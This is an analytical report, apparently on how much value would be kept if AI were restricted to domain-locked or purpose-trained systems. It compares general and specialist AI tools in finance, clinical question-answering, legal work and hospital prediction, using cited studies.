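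Even a real trading profit is a poor measure of what society would lose. If a fund buys shares a minute before good news reaches everyone else, most of its gain comes from whoever sold them. Time saved on research is a clearer benefit, but the benchmarks leave out the time people spend checking the output. In a Bloomberg poll of more than 100 senior people at British financial firms, reported by A-Team Insight, half named invented facts and numerical errors as their main obstacle to adopting AI.

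Checking an AI agent's answers can use up most of the time it saves. For a sample of the Finance Agent questions, Zhang and colleagues at Samaya found that experts typically needed 20 minutes for the easiest quarter and an hour for the hardest. Suppose a question takes an analyst 40 minutes, checking an agent's answer takes 15, and a wrong answer means starting again. An agent that is right half the time saves 5 minutes on average, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time saves 9, so ten more points of accuracy nearly double the saving. If the question takes only 20 minutes and checking still takes 15, the first agent adds 5 minutes on average and the second adds 3.

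## Medicine, where two studies of clinical AI tools disagree

In 2023, a specialised model and a general one scored almost the same on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM 2, made by fine-tuning the company's general model PaLM 2 on medical questions and answers, scored 86.5 per cent. GPT-4 scored 86.1 per cent without medical fine-tuning, according to a table of older results in *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026).

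Later that year, Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft raised GPT-4's score to 90.2 per cent without changing the model. Their method, Medprompt, finds practice questions similar to the exam question and shows them to GPT-4 with worked answers that GPT-4 wrote earlier. It then asks the exam question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer. GPT-4 with Medprompt scored higher than PaLM 2 with fine-tuning, although Medprompt still needed a stock of medical questions with known answers. Both models were general, so this was a comparison of two ways to adapt a general model to medicine.

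By 2026, doctors could choose between general chatbots and products made for clinicians. OpenEvidence is free to verified American clinicians and earns money from advertising. The company estimates that 40 per cent of physicians use it (Spichak 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). UpToDate Expert AI is an addition to UpToDate, a medical reference work that many hospitals subscribe to. Both products use retrieval-augmented generation, drawing on guidelines, research papers or expert summaries. In June 2026, two groups of researchers compared such tools with the leading general models and reached opposite conclusions.

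### General models ahead at NYU

The first study came from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Alyakin et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The test used 500 questions from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench, and 100 real queries from clinicians. HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, each with a list of criteria for grading the answer.

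On MedQA, Gemini scored 97.4 per cent, OpenEvidence 89.6 and UpToDate 88.4, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. GPT and Claude also beat both clinical tools. The table gives the results of the other two tests. For the real queries, the researchers also tested Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results.

| System | HealthBench (%) | Clinicians' rating on real queries (1 to 4) |
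|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The real queries are the best evidence of the three. NYU clinicians had typed them into the hospital's private version of GPT while caring for patients, and the queries were unpublished, so developers could not have trained their models on them. Twelve American clinicians rated the answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written them, with three raters for each answer. All 12 ranked the general models above the clinical tools, which did about as well as Google's free summary.

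OpenEvidence's lowest mark was for clarity, at 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that it communicated its knowledge poorly. In optional notes on answers they had marked down, raters made 18 complaints about disorganisation, 13 of them about OpenEvidence.

UpToDate refused to answer 19 per cent of the queries, compared with 6 per cent for the AI Overview and between 1 and 3 per cent for the other systems. If the raters gave refusals the lowest mark, UpToDate's remaining answers must have averaged about 3.7, as good as Gemini's. If they left refusals out, its answers really were worse. A refusal is inconvenient for a doctor but may be safer than a bad answer.

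The researchers found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or in hallucinations (invented facts). This is weak evidence that they are equally safe, because a sample of 100 queries can easily miss differences in rare errors. Raters noted omissions of safety-critical information 12 times for OpenEvidence and two to four times for each general model. But the notes were optional, so the counts may partly reflect which answers annoyed raters enough to make them comment.

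The raters often disagreed about individual answers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was between 0.10 and 0.20. But most disagreements were by one point in the rating, and the raters agreed much more on whether an answer was acceptable.

### Objections from reviewers and companies

According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, the first version of the study did not include the real queries. It relied on MedQA and HealthBench, and one OpenAI model graded all the HealthBench answers. A reviewer objected that OpenAI had made HealthBench, the grader and one of the top-scoring models. In response, the researchers added the real queries and replaced the grader with a panel of three models. Those three were the general models in the study, so the reviewer still found the grading circular. The researchers agreed to the reviewer's request to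 treat the clinicians' ratings as the main evidence.

The reviewers also worried that the researchers had reached the two kinds of system in different ways. The researchers typed each question into the clinical tools' websites by hand, because the companies did not offer them an API, a connection that lets one program send questions to another. They reached the general models through APIs, without the hidden instructions and limits of a website. The systems also differed in age on the two public benchmarks, where the researchers collected the clinical tools' answers in autumn 2025 and the general models' answers in February 2026. They tested all the systems on the real queries that February.

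Another objection was that general models might have seen the public questions in training. In *Benchmark bickering*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes how OpenEvidence tried to show this by putting common benchmark questions into other language models. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested a different set of models by giving them only a question's answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and models scored 7.4 percentage points higher on questions they could reconstruct. Even if memorization explained that whole difference, it would add only about two points to a model's total score, while Gemini beat OpenEvidence on MedQA by almost eight. Memorization could still have a larger effect, because a model may have seen a question it cannot reconstruct.

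OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. It accused the NYU group of a conflict of interest because the company had declined the group's request to use OpenEvidence for an in-house medical AI. Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, told Spichak that the group had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the results. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, and said the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard. The researchers had published their scoring guide and some example queries, but not all 100. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, argued that language models used as graders tend to reward answers that resemble their own, according to Palmer's (2026) STAT News article, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*

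In September, OpenEvidence announced that its new Darwin model was the first to score 100 per cent on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Three months earlier, the company had dismissed the same test as contaminated. The new score is little evidence of which kind of system is better, but it suggests that OpenEvidence's earlier deficit on exam questions was not permanent.

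### OpenEvidence ahead in a larger study

Three days after the NYU study appeared, OpenEvidence contacted another group of researchers and proposed a new comparison, according to Palmer. The researchers published it less than two weeks later. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June.

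The judges were 149 practising physicians from 36 states, who each received questions from their own specialty. They saw two answers side by side in identical formatting, without the names of the systems, and said which was better, and by how much, on five measures. Two-thirds, chosen at random, saw only the text of the answers, and the main analysis uses their judgements. The rest also saw the citations.

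The main result is each system's win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, averaged over the three other systems. Ties count as neither wins nor losses.

| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
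| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of checking | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

The 24.7-point lead on accuracy reflects which answers physicians judged more accurate, not how much more often OpenEvidence was right. Against GPT-5.5, for example, physicians found OpenEvidence more accurate in 45 per cent of comparisons, less accurate in about 15 per cent, and no different in the remaining 40 per cent. Most preferences were slight. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that physicians called "much better", the lead fell to 9.6 points.

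GPT-5.5 did poorly partly because its answers were short. Its answer was the shorter one in 83 per cent of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and more complete. In the few comparisons where its answer was longer, it won and lost on accuracy about equally often. OpenEvidence came out ahead whether its answers were longer or shorter, so length doesn't explain its lead.

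Physicians who saw the citations preferred OpenEvidence even more strongly, with a win difference of 59 points for source quality. The NYU study did not assess citations. In a separate test, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 references from OpenEvidence and confirmed none as invented (*Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*). They did not check whether the references supported the answers.

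OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection, supplied the questions from its own platform, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid those who completed it. Only 1.2 per cent completed it, and people who like AI tools may have been more willing to take part. About half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts. They favoured it on accuracy by 34 points, compared with 23 among the others. Familiarity may have helped OpenEvidence, but it cannot explain the whole lead.

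None of the researchers worked for OpenEvidence, they fixed their analysis in advance, and the statistician did not know which system was which. They have also published the questions, answers and ratings so others can check the judgements. But the physicians judged fairly quickly, taking a median of about two minutes to read two answers and compare them on five measures. Physicians who judged the same pair of answers agreed only modestly more often than they would have by chance, as in the NYU study.

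### Why the studies disagree

Each study took its real queries from users of the kind of system that performed better in it. NYU's clinicians had sent their queries to a version of GPT, and Feng's physicians had used OpenEvidence. People learn what a tool is good at and send it suitable questions. The physician Adam Rodman told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. If many doctors do the same, a sample of either tool's queries will favour that tool. Feng and colleagues also left out follow-up questions and requests for translation, summaries and documentation, which a general model might handle well.

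Oermann's more specific explanation to Palmer was that the NYU queries were short and those in the later study were far longer. That is hard to reconcile with the random sample of 20 questions that Feng and colleagues print, all of which are one sentence or less. One is only about managing pelvic inflammatory disease. Nobody outside NYU can compare the two sets properly until NYU publishes its queries.

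The choice of real queries cannot be the only reason, because the two groups also disagreed on questions from HealthBench. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored about 25 points below GPT-5.2 on these questions. In Feng's study, physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions and preferred OpenEvidence on all five measures, by 14 points on accuracy. The samples and model versions differed, but the scoring method probably mattered more. At NYU, three language models checked each answer against a fixed list of points. A physician comparing two answers can give credit for something the list leaves out, or decide that a point on it is unimportant.

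When Feng and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude, the three models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best. They ranked the other systems quite differently, and GPT-5.5 noticeably favored its own answers. Grading by language models does not by itself produce a win for general models, so HealthBench's lists of points may have hurt OpenEvidence more than the models that applied them did.

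Newer general models cannot explain the disagreement either. Feng's study used newer versions of GPT and Claude, which should have made it harder for OpenEvidence to compete. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. NYU's raters clearly preferred it to OpenEvidence in February, but Feng's physicians preferred OpenEvidence in June. OpenEvidence may have improved in those four months, but it publishes no version numbers.

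OpenEvidence may also have done better in Feng's study because Feng's group reached it through an API, whereas NYU's had to use the website. Other researchers who tested clinical tools both ways found that answers from the websites scored lower in every case, although they ran the two tests at slightly different times. The NYU study could therefore have understated what the clinical tools can do, while fairly describing what a doctor got from the website.

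The two studies also used different raters. NYU's 12 clinicians scored each answer separately, apparently regardless of specialty. A cardiologist judging an answer about skin disease might reward clear writing, because errors are harder to spot outside their own field. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that overall ratings favour general models because they write more fluently. Feng's specialists were better placed to judge accuracy, but the answer a specialist prefers may not be the most useful one for a family doctor.

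### A third comparison with neutral questions

The researchers who compared websites with APIs did not take their questions from either kind of chatbot. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* from 100 written requests for advice that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists at Stanford. They changed the details to protect patients' privacy and made ten variations of each case. Physicians then rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much harm would come from wrongly taking or omitting them.

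In July 2026 the group added results for tools from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. UpToDate did not take part. The clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 5.4 per cent of cases, compared with 8.9 to 24.6 per cent for the general models, according to Palmer. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 per cent of cases. Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or follow-up visit.

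These results support Feng's and don't rely on questions from OpenEvidence's users. Gemini, a general model, did the grading, so any favouritism should have helped the general models. But the benchmark rewards thoroughness. The physicians rated only medical harm, not cost, so a long list of harmless tests would lose few marks. The paediatrician Joel Selanikio, who likes OpenEvidence, told Spichak that following all its recommendations for every patient would be "a huge waste of resources".

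Some of the clinical tools' advantage probably comes from their built-in instructions. When Wu and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse. The researchers suggest that the clinical tools already had carefully written instructions, which the new prompt may have interfered with. The clinical tools remained ahead as a group, but as with Medprompt, anyone with a general model can copy part of what a specialist product adds. General models also improved when a strong one reviewed an answer from another company's model.

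The evidence slightly favours the clinical tools for questions about managing a patient. Feng's study had many more raters, matched them to their specialties and published its data, and NOHARM supports the same conclusion using independent questions. The NYU result is still good evidence that a doctor who uses a clinical tool's website for the sort of question people ask GPT may get a worse answer.

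### Products built on language models

The dispute is about which product to buy, and neither study tested a purpose-trained medical system. A reviewer of the NYU paper pointed out that OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are also built on language models, and that both are general-purpose within medicine, since they take questions from every specialty. The makers have not disclosed how they built these products. Each combines a language model with a search system, a collection of sources, hidden instructions and a page layout, any of which could have determined the result. Both research groups also let the general models search the web.

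A rule that permitted domain-locked deployments would therefore preserve nearly all of the value in answering doctors' questions, whichever study is right. Doctors could keep using OpenEvidence if it gives the best answers, and if Gemini does, Google or a hospital could offer a version confined to medicine. Adding a clinical product's search system and instructions to that version might improve its answers.

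As with office writing, the loss would depend on how broadly regulators defined the permitted field. A licence for "medicine" could let one assistant check a dose, translate instructions for a patient and write to an insurer, but a licence for clinical reference would cover only the dose check.

### MedGemma and the effect of size

Google's MedGemma models show how far medical training can make up for a model's small size. Google made them by training its small general Gemma models for medicine. Anyone can download them, so a hospital can run one on its own computers and patients' records can stay in the building. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested the versions with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, along with 12 general models, on 3,076 questions from MedQA and three other medical benchmarks.

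MedGemma 27B answered 84.7 per cent correctly, less than four points behind the best model. It beat two much larger general models, Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) and Mistral Large 3 (675 billion). The 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma scored 78.1 per cent and beat three general models two to five times its size. On MedQA alone, MedGemma 27B scored 92 per cent, higher than Med-PaLM 2 or GPT-4 scored in 2023.

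However, multiple-choice scores overstate what these models can do. When the researchers removed the answer options and asked for an answer in words, average accuracy across the 12 models in their main comparison fell from 82 to 51 per cent. They left PubMedQA out of this test because its answers are always yes, no or maybe. MedGemma 4B lost 40 points and MedGemma 27B lost 38, the two largest drops. GPT-5.6 Luna, a general model from OpenAI, lost about 24, so its lead over MedGemma 27B on the same questions grew from under 4 points to about 17.

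Medical training may have improved MedGemma's ability to recognise correct answers more than its ability to produce them, though MedGemma 4B's drop was close to average on one of the three benchmarks. Differences in age and size may also have contributed. Google released MedGemma in May 2025, and OpenAI released Luna in July 2026. But doctors don't choose from four answers in practice, so the 17-point gap is probably the better guide to what a hospital would lose by replacing Luna with MedGemma.

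General models showed a milder version of the same effect. Each company's larger model led its smaller one by an average of 13.4 points without answer options and 10.1 points with them. A ceiling on model size or computing power would therefore reduce AI's usefulness in medical practice more than exam scores suggest, though the loss should shrink over time. Qwen 3.5 9B, a general model with 9 billion parameters, scored 92 per cent on MedQA in 2026, enough to beat every leading model of early 2023.

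### What a purpose-trained rule would leave doctors

A law that permitted only purpose-trained systems would ban MedGemma, which started as a general model. PubMedGPT is the closest thing to a legal substitute in the older results that Nananukul and Kejriwal list. Stanford University and the company MosaicML trained it from the start on biomedical papers. It had the best fine-tuned MedQA score of 2022, 50.3 per cent, which is below the pass mark of 60. Codex, OpenAI's programming model, scored 60.2 per cent that year with a few worked examples and no medical training.

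PubMedGPT had only 2.7 billion parameters, so it does not show how well a large medical model built with today's methods would do, and nobody seems to have built one. Such a model could learn a great deal from papers, textbooks and patients' records, which also contain plenty of ordinary English. But doctors ask about patients who can't afford a drug, live alone or misunderstand instructions, and medical papers don't cover these problems in much depth. The rule would have less effect on AI that reads scans or predicts from hospital records which patients will deteriorate, since developers often train these systems for one purpose.

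Without a good purpose-trained model, doctors would go back to searching reference works and journals. Wu and colleagues tested roughly this alternative in a randomised trial with 101 generalist physicians. Each physician wrote plans for six of the Stanford cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked, including clinical AI products. The plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI.

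The improvement was modest. Some physicians never used the AI, and those who did exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average. They often left out its good recommendations, and their plans scored below those of leading models working alone. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, they would have beaten both their actual scores and the model's. Doctors would therefore lose less benefit under a strict rule today than the models' own scores suggest, but they would lose more if they learned to use the advice.

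How much patients would lose is unknown. These researchers all scored written answers or plans, and none followed patients or measured the time doctors saved. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. An economist can assign medical question-answering a high retention rate under a domain-locked rule with some confidence, but there is no measured gain in health or working time to apply that rate to.

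## Legal work, where a general model and a specialist tool were tried side by side

Law has a trial that measures how much time each kind of tool saves, which medicine lacks. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues had law students work without AI, with a general model, and with a specialist legal tool. The general model was o1-preview, an early release of o1, which OpenAI used to build its programming-contest system. The specialist tool was Vincent AI, from the legal research company vLex. Vincent looks up cases and statutes in vLex's library before it answers, and provides ready-made prompts suited to the task.

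In the study, 127 students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan did six assignments in October 2024. (Clio, which now sells Vincent, puts the number at 137 in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*) The assignments resembled a junior lawyer's work, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Students wrote an email to a client, a memo for a partner, a non-disclosure agreement, a motion to combine lawsuits, and a letter about whether a non-compete agreement was enforceable. They also analysed a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit.

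Each student did two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. Each student's assignments were matched to these conditions at random, as Needham (2025) explains in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, so about 42 students did each assignment under each condition. The graders did not know which tool, if any, a student had used.

### Speed, quality and invented facts

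Both tools saved time on five of the six assignments. Vincent cut the time by 14 to 37 per cent and o1-preview by 12 to 28 per cent, according to LawSites' *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). Each tool also raised the quality of four assignments, Vincent by 8 to 15 per cent and o1-preview by 10 to 28 per cent. Neither improved the non-disclosure agreement.

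Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments, which Vincent did not. Neither tool made the work consistently more accurate, and Vincent made it less accurate in one assignment.

In a questionnaire afterwards, students rated o1-preview better for speed and Vincent better for quality, the opposite of what the trial found. The programmers in METR's study had similarly misjudged their tools, so lawyers' opinions of their software are probably unreliable evidence of what they would lose without it.

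vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) reports 4 invented facts or citations in the work students did without AI, 3 in their work with Vincent and 11 in their work with o1-preview. Each count covers about 250 assignments, so inventions were rare in all three cases. The counts are also too small to be sure that the two tools differ. If the tools were equally prone to inventing things, chance would still produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 about 6 per cent of the time.

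### Calculating a retention rate

Unlike most productivity trials, this one measured two tools against the same baseline, so dividing Vincent's gain by o1-preview's gives the retention rate for a lawyer who had to switch from o1-preview to Vincent. The table uses the ranges from the working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* and from LawSites. The last column divides the midpoint of Vincent's range by that of o1-preview's.

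| Measure | Gain with o1-preview | Gain with Vincent | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 12–28% | 14–37% | 128% |
| Quality | 10–28% | 8–15% | 61% |
| Productivity | 34–140% | 38–115% | 88% |

Productivity is the best single measure because it appears to combine speed with quality. (A 37 per cent cut in time would by itself raise output per hour by only 59 per cent.) The midpoint productivity gains are 76.5 per cent for Vincent and 87 per cent for o1-preview, a retention rate of 88 per cent.

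That figure is very rough. A midpoint depends only on the two most extreme assignments and may be far from the average. Dividing Vincent's productivity gain by o1-preview's gives 112 per cent at the lower ends of their ranges and 82 per cent at the upper ends. On a single assignment the rate could be as low as 27 per cent, if Vincent's smallest gain and o1-preview's largest came from the same one. With only about 42 students in each group, chance could also account for a ten-point gap between the tools. The 2026 journal version gives a range of 50 to 130 per cent for both tools' productivity gains, so the ends of the overall range moved by 10 to 16 points between versions, at least as much as the gap between the tools' midpoints.

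The rate also depends on what the client is paying for. A firm that wanted routine letters done quickly would have lost nothing by switching to Vincent and might have gained, but one that wanted deeper analysis could have lost much of the benefit.

Under a rule that permitted domain-locked deployments, the true rate would probably be close to 100 per cent rather than 88. Lawyers would not be limited to Vincent as it was in October 2024, because vLex or a competitor could build a legal product on o1-preview and connect it to a library. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that combining the two approaches could bring larger improvements than either one alone, and LawSites reports that legal software companies were already combining them.

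The trial gives no rate for a rule that permitted only purpose-trained systems, because Vincent also ran on general-purpose language models. Needham describes tools of this type as generative AI combined with legal source materials. Much like the medical studies, the trial compared two ways of giving a lawyer a general model. Because the two products differed in both the model and the library, Vincent's smaller effect on quality may have come from a weaker underlying model. A product can be confined to law without using a weaker model.

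### What a legal library adds

Legal tools that look up real cases can still hallucinate often, although Vincent produced few hallucinations. Some vendors had advertised that looking up real cases solves the problem, and Magesh and Surani (2024) tested their claims in *Hallucination-Free?*. They found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, two of the largest legal publishers, hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. GPT-4 hallucinated more often.

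Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary of the study, says one reason is that the right legal source is hard to find. Law builds up over time through judges' opinions, so several cases may seem to answer a question when only one settles it. A tool that retrieves the wrong case can give a false answer with a real citation, and a hurried lawyer may be less likely to catch that error than an invented citation.

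The error rate of 17 to 33 per cent can't be compared directly with the three fabrications in about 250 assignments, because the studies counted different things. Magesh and Surani judged the tools' own answers to research questions, many of them difficult. Schwarcz and colleagues examined finished work, which the students had been able to correct. Clio compares the legal tools' error rates with rates of 58 to 88 per cent for general models, but the general models' rates come from another study with different questions, so the gap is a poor measure of what the library adds.

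Newer general models can search the web, which seems to have removed much of the specialist tools' advantage. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT and three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) in July 2025 on 200 research questions that six law firms had helped to write. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing where they came from. ChatGPT scored 80 per cent for accuracy, and the legal products scored between 78 and 81 per cent.

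The legal products scored an average of six points higher on sources. Sources made up 40 per cent of the total score, so this was worth about 2.4 points overall. ChatGPT did better on questions that required very recent information, because it could search the open web while the legal products often kept to their own databases. It was also the only participant that did not do worse on questions involving more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 of these.

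The best legal products may have a larger lead than this. All the market leaders were missing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vals AI also sent each question as a single prompt, without follow-up questions or the specialised workflows that legal companies sell. But companies could withdraw their products before publication, which would tend to remove bad results, and some participants were Vals AI's customers.

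Vals AI gave the same questions to practising lawyers, who could use any research tool except generative AI, which is close to what a strict rule would leave them. The lawyers scored 69 per cent overall, compared with 74 to 78 per cent for the AI products. Part of the gap came from the lawyers' shorter answers, which left out points on the marking guide. The lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question. In one question, they correctly understood "sponsor" and "broker" to refer to a sale of securities, while some of the AI products thought the question was about real estate.

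Small differences in accuracy can matter more in law than in office writing, because courts punish lawyers who cite cases that don't exist. By July 2026 one database listed over 1,700 court decisions worldwide that involved material invented by AI, according to Clio. A domain-locked rule might prevent some of these mistakes if it moved lawyers from open chatbots to tools with sources they could check. But the cases also involve people who represent themselves, and these people are less likely to pay for a legal tool. Unless someone offered them a cheap one, they would lose the help they get from chatbots too.

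### Trials with newer tools

Later trials have used newer tools, but they mostly compare AI with no AI. In one trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students wrote a memo drawing together a set of legal materials. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, those who used AI finished sooner and produced work that was 50 to 70 per cent better. They also did better on a later analysis that everyone wrote without AI. When everyone then used AI to revise their memos, weak drafts often improved but some strong ones got worse.

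Recent tools in the trial produced better work than earlier ones, Law360 reports in *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. An older trial with GPT-4 had found large time savings but little or no improvement in quality. If general models were capped at about GPT-4's level, lawyers might therefore keep much of the time savings but lose most of the improvement in quality, although the trials used different tasks.

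The economist David Autor and six Google researchers tested a custom tool for drafting patent applications in a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that access to the tool raised the quality of drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. Only 91 of the lawyers finished the experiment, and Google, which paid for it, was a client of the firms.

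The lawyers later reviewed an application without AI. According to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, senior lawyers who had used the tool showed better judgement than senior lawyers who had not, but junior lawyers did not improve on average. Experienced lawyers might therefore keep part of the gain if a rule barred the tool. In the customer support trial, by contrast, novices gained most while people had the assistant.

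Longer assignments are still difficult for general models. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that when Vals AI tested AI agents on multi-step legal work in October 2026, the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks. Agents therefore probably account for little of the gain measured in law so far, but the loss from a rule restricting them would grow as they improved.

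### A court tool and the limits of narrow training

A tool for courts in Los Angeles is highly specialised but still depends on a general model. Companies that buy unpaid debts file thousands of lawsuits there, and most defendants never respond. The court can then grant a default judgment, but its staff must first check, in about four minutes per case, that the company has met over a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe the tool, an assistant they built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It checks seven broad requirements and highlights the evidence for each answer in the case file.

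In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant took 26 per cent less time per requirement, a saving of about 90 seconds per case. Their accuracy rose from about 88 to 94 per cent. The extra accuracy may be worth more than the time saved, because the court had rejected none of a sample of 92 requests for judgment, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

A domain-locked rule would preserve this whole gain. Under a stricter rule, someone could try to train a system only for these checks, since each has a yes-or-no answer, but finding enough examples would be difficult. Worledge and colleagues had at least three people label each of 188 cases, at an average of 14 minutes per label, which took over 130 hours in total. Even then, the cases contained no failures on two of the seven requirements for a system to learn from. The general model needed only 20 of the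 cases for development, leaving the rest for testing.

Simpler kinds of legal help, such as highlighting important passages, might be easier to provide without general-purpose models. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and others in which AI highlighting cut the time students spent on legal complaints by 30 per cent without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time. Highlighting is a form of classification, which small purpose-trained models do well in finance when they have enough labelled examples.

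Drafting letters and memos would be harder to preserve, though law may suit narrow training better than medicine does. vLex has over a billion legal documents, and court opinions describe almost every kind of human dispute in fairly ordinary English. A model trained only on such text might learn much of what a lawyer needs, just as OpenAI's early code models apparently learned much of what they needed from code. But none of these trials tested such a model, so the retention rate for legal drafting under a strict rule is a guess.

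## Hospital prediction, protein structure and mammography, where purpose-trained systems do well

Some valuable work consists of asking one question about thousands of similar cases, unlike drafting a legal letter, which can draw on almost anything a model knows. Hospitals, for example, want to predict which patients will soon be readmitted. At NYU Langone Health, general chatbots beat clinical tools at answering doctors' questions, but researchers there found that a small model trained on the hospital's own records was better at this kind of prediction.

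*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Oermann and Chen, 2025) describes Lang1, a family of language models with between 100 million and 7 billion parameters. NYU trained them from scratch on patient notes and internet text, then fine-tuned them on five tasks: predicting readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay and insurer refusal to pay, and estimating how much chronic illness a patient had. The researchers built the test from 668,331 notes and took the main scores from notes written in 2024, later than any of the training notes.

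The scores are given as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who returned within 30 days than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 50 per cent and a perfect model scores 100. AUROC suits rare events. Only about 11 per cent of NYU's patients returned within 30 days, so a program that always predicted "no" would be right about 89 per cent of the time, but its AUROC would be 50 per cent.

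Without fine-tuning, all the models, including Lang1, GPT-4o and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, did poorly on four of the five tasks. Their scores on those tasks ranged from 37 to 72 per cent, so some did worse than guessing. On the fifth, predicting death in hospital, the best score was 94 per cent. After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 beat the best untuned score on every task, by 1.7 points on deaths and 23.7 on insurance refusals. It also beat two fine-tuned general models, one 70 times its size, by 3.6 to 6.8 points.

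A note written on admission describes how ill the patient is, which probably explains why general medical knowledge was enough to predict deaths. Whether an insurer will pay depends on the practices of insurers and the hospital's billing office, which a model could learn little about from the internet. During its initial training on notes, Lang1 steadily improved at reading comprehension, but its predictions stayed close to guessing until the researchers trained it on notes labelled with what had happened next.

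An earlier paper, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), found a similar result. Clinical models with 345 million parameters beat much larger general models prompted with only instructions and a few examples, even when there was little labelled data for fine-tuning the clinical models.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the large general model, though. NYU adjusted all of Lang1's parameters but used low-rank adaptation on the 70-billion-parameter model, because full fine-tuning would not fit on its computers. The fine-tuned models also read only the first 512 tokens of each note, so a large model's ability to use long documents may have gone unused. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are now old, and newer models may predict better without tuning.

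### How much general text a hospital model needs

Lang1 had a good deal of general training. NYU collected 627 billion tokens of internet text and 80 billion of clinical text, but trained Lang1 on equal amounts of each. The 1-billion-parameter model processed about 315 billion tokens in all, so it must have gone through the clinical text about twice and only a quarter of the internet text. A regulator who permitted only purpose-trained systems might therefore reject Lang1, as they might BloombergGPT.

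But the hospital could probably comply with little loss of accuracy. Jiang and colleagues also trained versions on patient notes alone, and they report that adding internet text made little difference to the predictions. They kept the internet text partly to give the model general knowledge, which these five tasks hardly require. The initial training did matter, since a model that skipped it and learned only from labelled notes scored about 7 points lower on predicting readmissions.

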